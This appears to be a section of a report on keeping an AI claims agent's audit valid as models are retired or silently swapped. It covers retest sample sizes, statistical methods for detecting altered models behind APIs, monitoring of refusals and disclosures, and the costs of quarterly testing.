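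Fixed versions are eventually retired too. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. In October 2026, however, it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, and a post on OpenAI's forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI cites neither in its list of retirements.

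Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for retiring publicly released models, and some cloud companies that offer Claude set their own retirement dates. A full test of the claims agent takes six weeks, so 60 days' notice would leave the supplier 18 days to choose a replacement and adapt the agent to it.

Once OpenAI or Anthropic has retired a model, requests to it fail, so the company using it is unlikely to miss the change. Google, however, often sends the requests to another model. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was answering requests for that model with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, reports that requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, after two weeks' notice. Google assures customers that their existing software will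 keep working, but the claims agent would then be running on a model that the evaluator had never tested.

The effect of a model's retirement depends on which Google service the supplier uses. According to Google's *model versions*, requests for a retired model on its cloud platform typically return an error. The company's contract should therefore name both the service and the model version, and require the supplier to pass on any retirement notice within a few days.

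### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the assumptions and conditions it depends on, and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review what changes slowly, such as governance, do extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for what changes quickly, such as configuration.

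If findings lapse automatically, the company doesn't decide whether its own report is still valid. A program could compare the agent's live settings with the dated record every night and alert the evaluator and the banks to any difference. The program would miss the developer's hidden changes, because the record doesn't contain them.

The company's two testable claims lapse if anyone changes any recorded part of the system. That rule is simple but too strict, since correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions would void a $150,000 test. It could even do harm, because a supplier that finds a leak should repair it the same afternoon, but the company would have a reason to delay if the repair invalidated its report.

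It would be better to classify changes in advance and allow urgent repairs if a retest follows within two weeks. The evaluator should approve the classification, because the company saves money whenever it calls a change minor. In the schedule below, a short retest uses about 1,000 closed claims, 300 new hostile attempts, or both.

| Change | How the company finds out | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in a standard email | Its own or the supplier's records | No test, but record the change |
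| A new exclusion in the travel policy | Its own records | Short retest of refusals under that policy |
| Rewritten instructions for the agent | The supplier's notice | Short retest of refusals and disclosure |
| A new tool, or access to more customer records | Its own records or the supplier's notice | Full test of disclosure; short retest of refusals if the tool affects decisions |
| New settings or filters at the developer | A notice, an outside check or odd results in monitoring | Short retest of both; full test if the results are worse |
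| A new model | The developer's notice, through the supplier | Full test of both before the switch |
| Claims in a new language | Its own records | Full test in that language; the old findings still hold for the others |
| A serious disclosure in live use | Monitoring or a complaint | Suspend the finding on disclosure, repair the fault, then run a full test |

Small changes can add up, so the schedule should also require a short retest after, say, ten changes that needed none individually.

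### How large a retest must be

Imagine that version 3.2 made the same decision as experienced claims handlers on 95% of small claims, and that an update lowers this to 92%. With 30,000 small claims a month, the agent would make 900 more wrong decisions every month. To detect such a fall by testing the two versions on separate sets of cases, the evaluator needs this many cases for each version:

n = 7.85 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.03² ≈ 1,060

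The number 7.85 reflects two choices. At the 5% significance level, the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference between versions that are equally good. With 80% power, the evaluator will detect a real fall to 92% four times out of five. The expression in brackets measures how much the scores vary by chance, and 0.03 is the size of the fall. Detecting a fall half as large would take nearly four times as many cases.

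A supplier might instead offer a quick check of 100 cases per version. On average, the old version would make five errors and the new one eight, a fall in accuracy of three percentage points. But the gap between two such scores typically varies by about 3.5 points by chance. To rule out chance at the 5% level, the evaluator would need to see the new version score about seven points worse, which would happen only about 14% of the time. The other 86% of the time, the supplier could truthfully report "no significant difference" despite the fall in accuracy.

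The evaluator needs fewer cases if it runs the same ones through both versions. If the new version gets 5% of cases wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 2% that the old one got wrong, about 610 cases are enough. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching. The evaluator has to run the comparison before the old model becomes unavailable, unless it has saved the old version's decision on every case.

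Retests of this size are almost useless for detecting rare failures. The company tolerates one disclosure in 100,000 claims. If the rate rose to 1 in 10,000, a retest with 1,060 ordinary conversations would have only a 10% chance of including a single disclosure. The live agent would make about four disclosures a month, which the company could find by checking its own traffic.

### Detecting an altered model from outside

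Some statistical tests can detect a changed model from its replies, without the developer's help. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 live model services every hour for more than four months. Each service returned the probabilities its model gave to the most likely first words of its reply. These probabilities vary from one request to the next, but a lasting shift in their averages suggests something has changed.

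The researchers found 37 suspected changes, none in OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two wouldn't give details, so it is unclear how many were real. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities.

The method in their 2026 study needs only the text of a model's replies. At the lowest temperature, the setting that controls how random replies are, a model should always begin with its most likely word. For a few prompts, though, two first words are almost equally likely, and tiny rounding differences determine which one appears. Even a slight change to the model tends to make one word clearly more likely than the other. A tester can therefore search for such prompts, record which first words come back, and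 check later whether one of them no longer appears.

Chauvin and colleagues tried this on small open-weight models that they had deliberately altered. They measured success as the probability that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. With five prompts, each sent three times, the method achieved 0.90. The next-best method that used only text achieved 0.61 at the same cost, about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. They then monitored 53 live services for 23 days and flagged eight as changed. One host's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

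The researchers found suitable prompts for only about three-quarters of the 131 services they searched, and the method fails if a service hides the start of the model's output, as happens with some reasoning models. The tester must also be able to control the temperature, but Anthropic removed that setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and Google has dropped it for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The method is therefore of little use for many of the newest closed models.

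A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for prompts that look like ordinary use, unlike a prompt containing only "x".

Mei and colleagues use ordinary prompts to catch a host that saves money by sending part of its traffic to a cheaper model. They calculate how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, adjust for the host's settings and count the replies that still look odd. When a host swapped the model on 10% of requests, a test with 200 requests caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The test wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time.

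The test is much weaker when the substitute is the previous release of the same model. With short replies, it detected that swap 33% or 42% of the time, depending on who served the old model. With long replies from the developer's own platform, it almost never did. Mei and colleagues also need the advertised model's weights, so they can't test closed models.

If the claims agent runs on an open-weight model, the supplier can run such a test for less than a dollar, plus a few minutes on a graphics chip. The supplier should treat an alarm as a reason to retest the agent. At a false alarm rate of 6.9%, daily tests would produce about 25 false alarms a year, so the supplier should repeat the test before calling the evaluator. With a closed model, the company has to rely mostly on the developer's notices, attested serving where the developer offers it, and monitoring its own agent.

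### Monitoring the agent in use

For each claim, the log should include the agent's version, the records it opened, the messages it sent, its decision and whether staff overturned it. A program can then search the messages from all 40,000 monthly claims for other customers' contact details, as in the evaluator's test, though it will still miss subtler leaks.

Claims handlers can monitor the agent's refusals by reviewing a random sample of 300 refused small claims each month. If the agent is exactly at its limit, the sample would include about 13 wrongful refusals, because the agent refuses about 3,135 small claims a month, 135 of them wrongly. A random sample of 300 valid small claims would include only one or two, too few to reveal a trend. If wrongful refusals doubled, the sample of refusals would include about 25. An alarm set at 20 would catch the doubling more than four times in five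 and go off falsely in fewer than one month in 20. At ten minutes a file, the review takes about 50 hours a month, plus a few hours for a second handler to check the claims that the first would have paid. Claims left undecided for 30 days also belong in the sample, since the company counts them as refusals.

Complaints and staff reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. A rise in complaints is a useful warning, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because people who are harmed may not know the system was involved. For example, a woman whose former husband got her address through the system may never learn how he found it.

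The company runs all this monitoring itself, so a bank may want an outsider to check it. An evaluator can do much of that without seeing customers' data:

- It can choose which refusals the handlers review by picking numbers from a list that the company has already fixed with a digital fingerprint.
- It can check the company's program and reviewers much as it checked its own grader, by slipping 20 invented disclosures in among the real conversations.
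- It can supply a counting program that runs on the company's computers and releases only totals, once the company's staff have read the code.
- It can have the company include in each entry of the incident log a fingerprint of the entry before. If the evaluator keeps the latest fingerprint each month, the company can't later delete or rewrite an older entry unnoticed.

Staff could still fail to record a disclosure in the incident log, and the handlers could be too lenient towards the agent. The evaluator should therefore also visit the office occasionally to read a few of the real files.

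### Testing every three months

AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents, requires tests every three months. If a fault appears at a random time, the next test is six and a half weeks away on average, and the claims agent handles about 60,000 claims in that time. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, so a model can be released and replaced between two quarterly tests.

Testing on a fixed schedule still has advantages. It doesn't depend on anyone noticing or admitting a change, and it can catch attacks invented since the last test, even if the agent has stayed the same. The company could therefore run hostile tests every quarter and repeat the rest when the system changes.

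Four full tests a year at $150,000 each would cost $600,000. The company could instead buy two full tests, a round of hostile attempts in each of the other two quarters, and two short retests after changes. If each of the four smaller jobs cost $20,000, the total would be $380,000. Having staff review refusals every month, which would also check the agent's real decisions, might add $40,000. The total would then be $420,000, or $180,000 less than four full tests.

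The saving disappears if the supplier moves to a new model several times a year, because each move requires a full test. The supplier can avoid some of these moves by choosing a model that its developer plans to keep available. Anthropic, for example, doesn't expect to retire Claude Opus 5.5 before 22 September 2027, three weeks after the company's testable claims expire.
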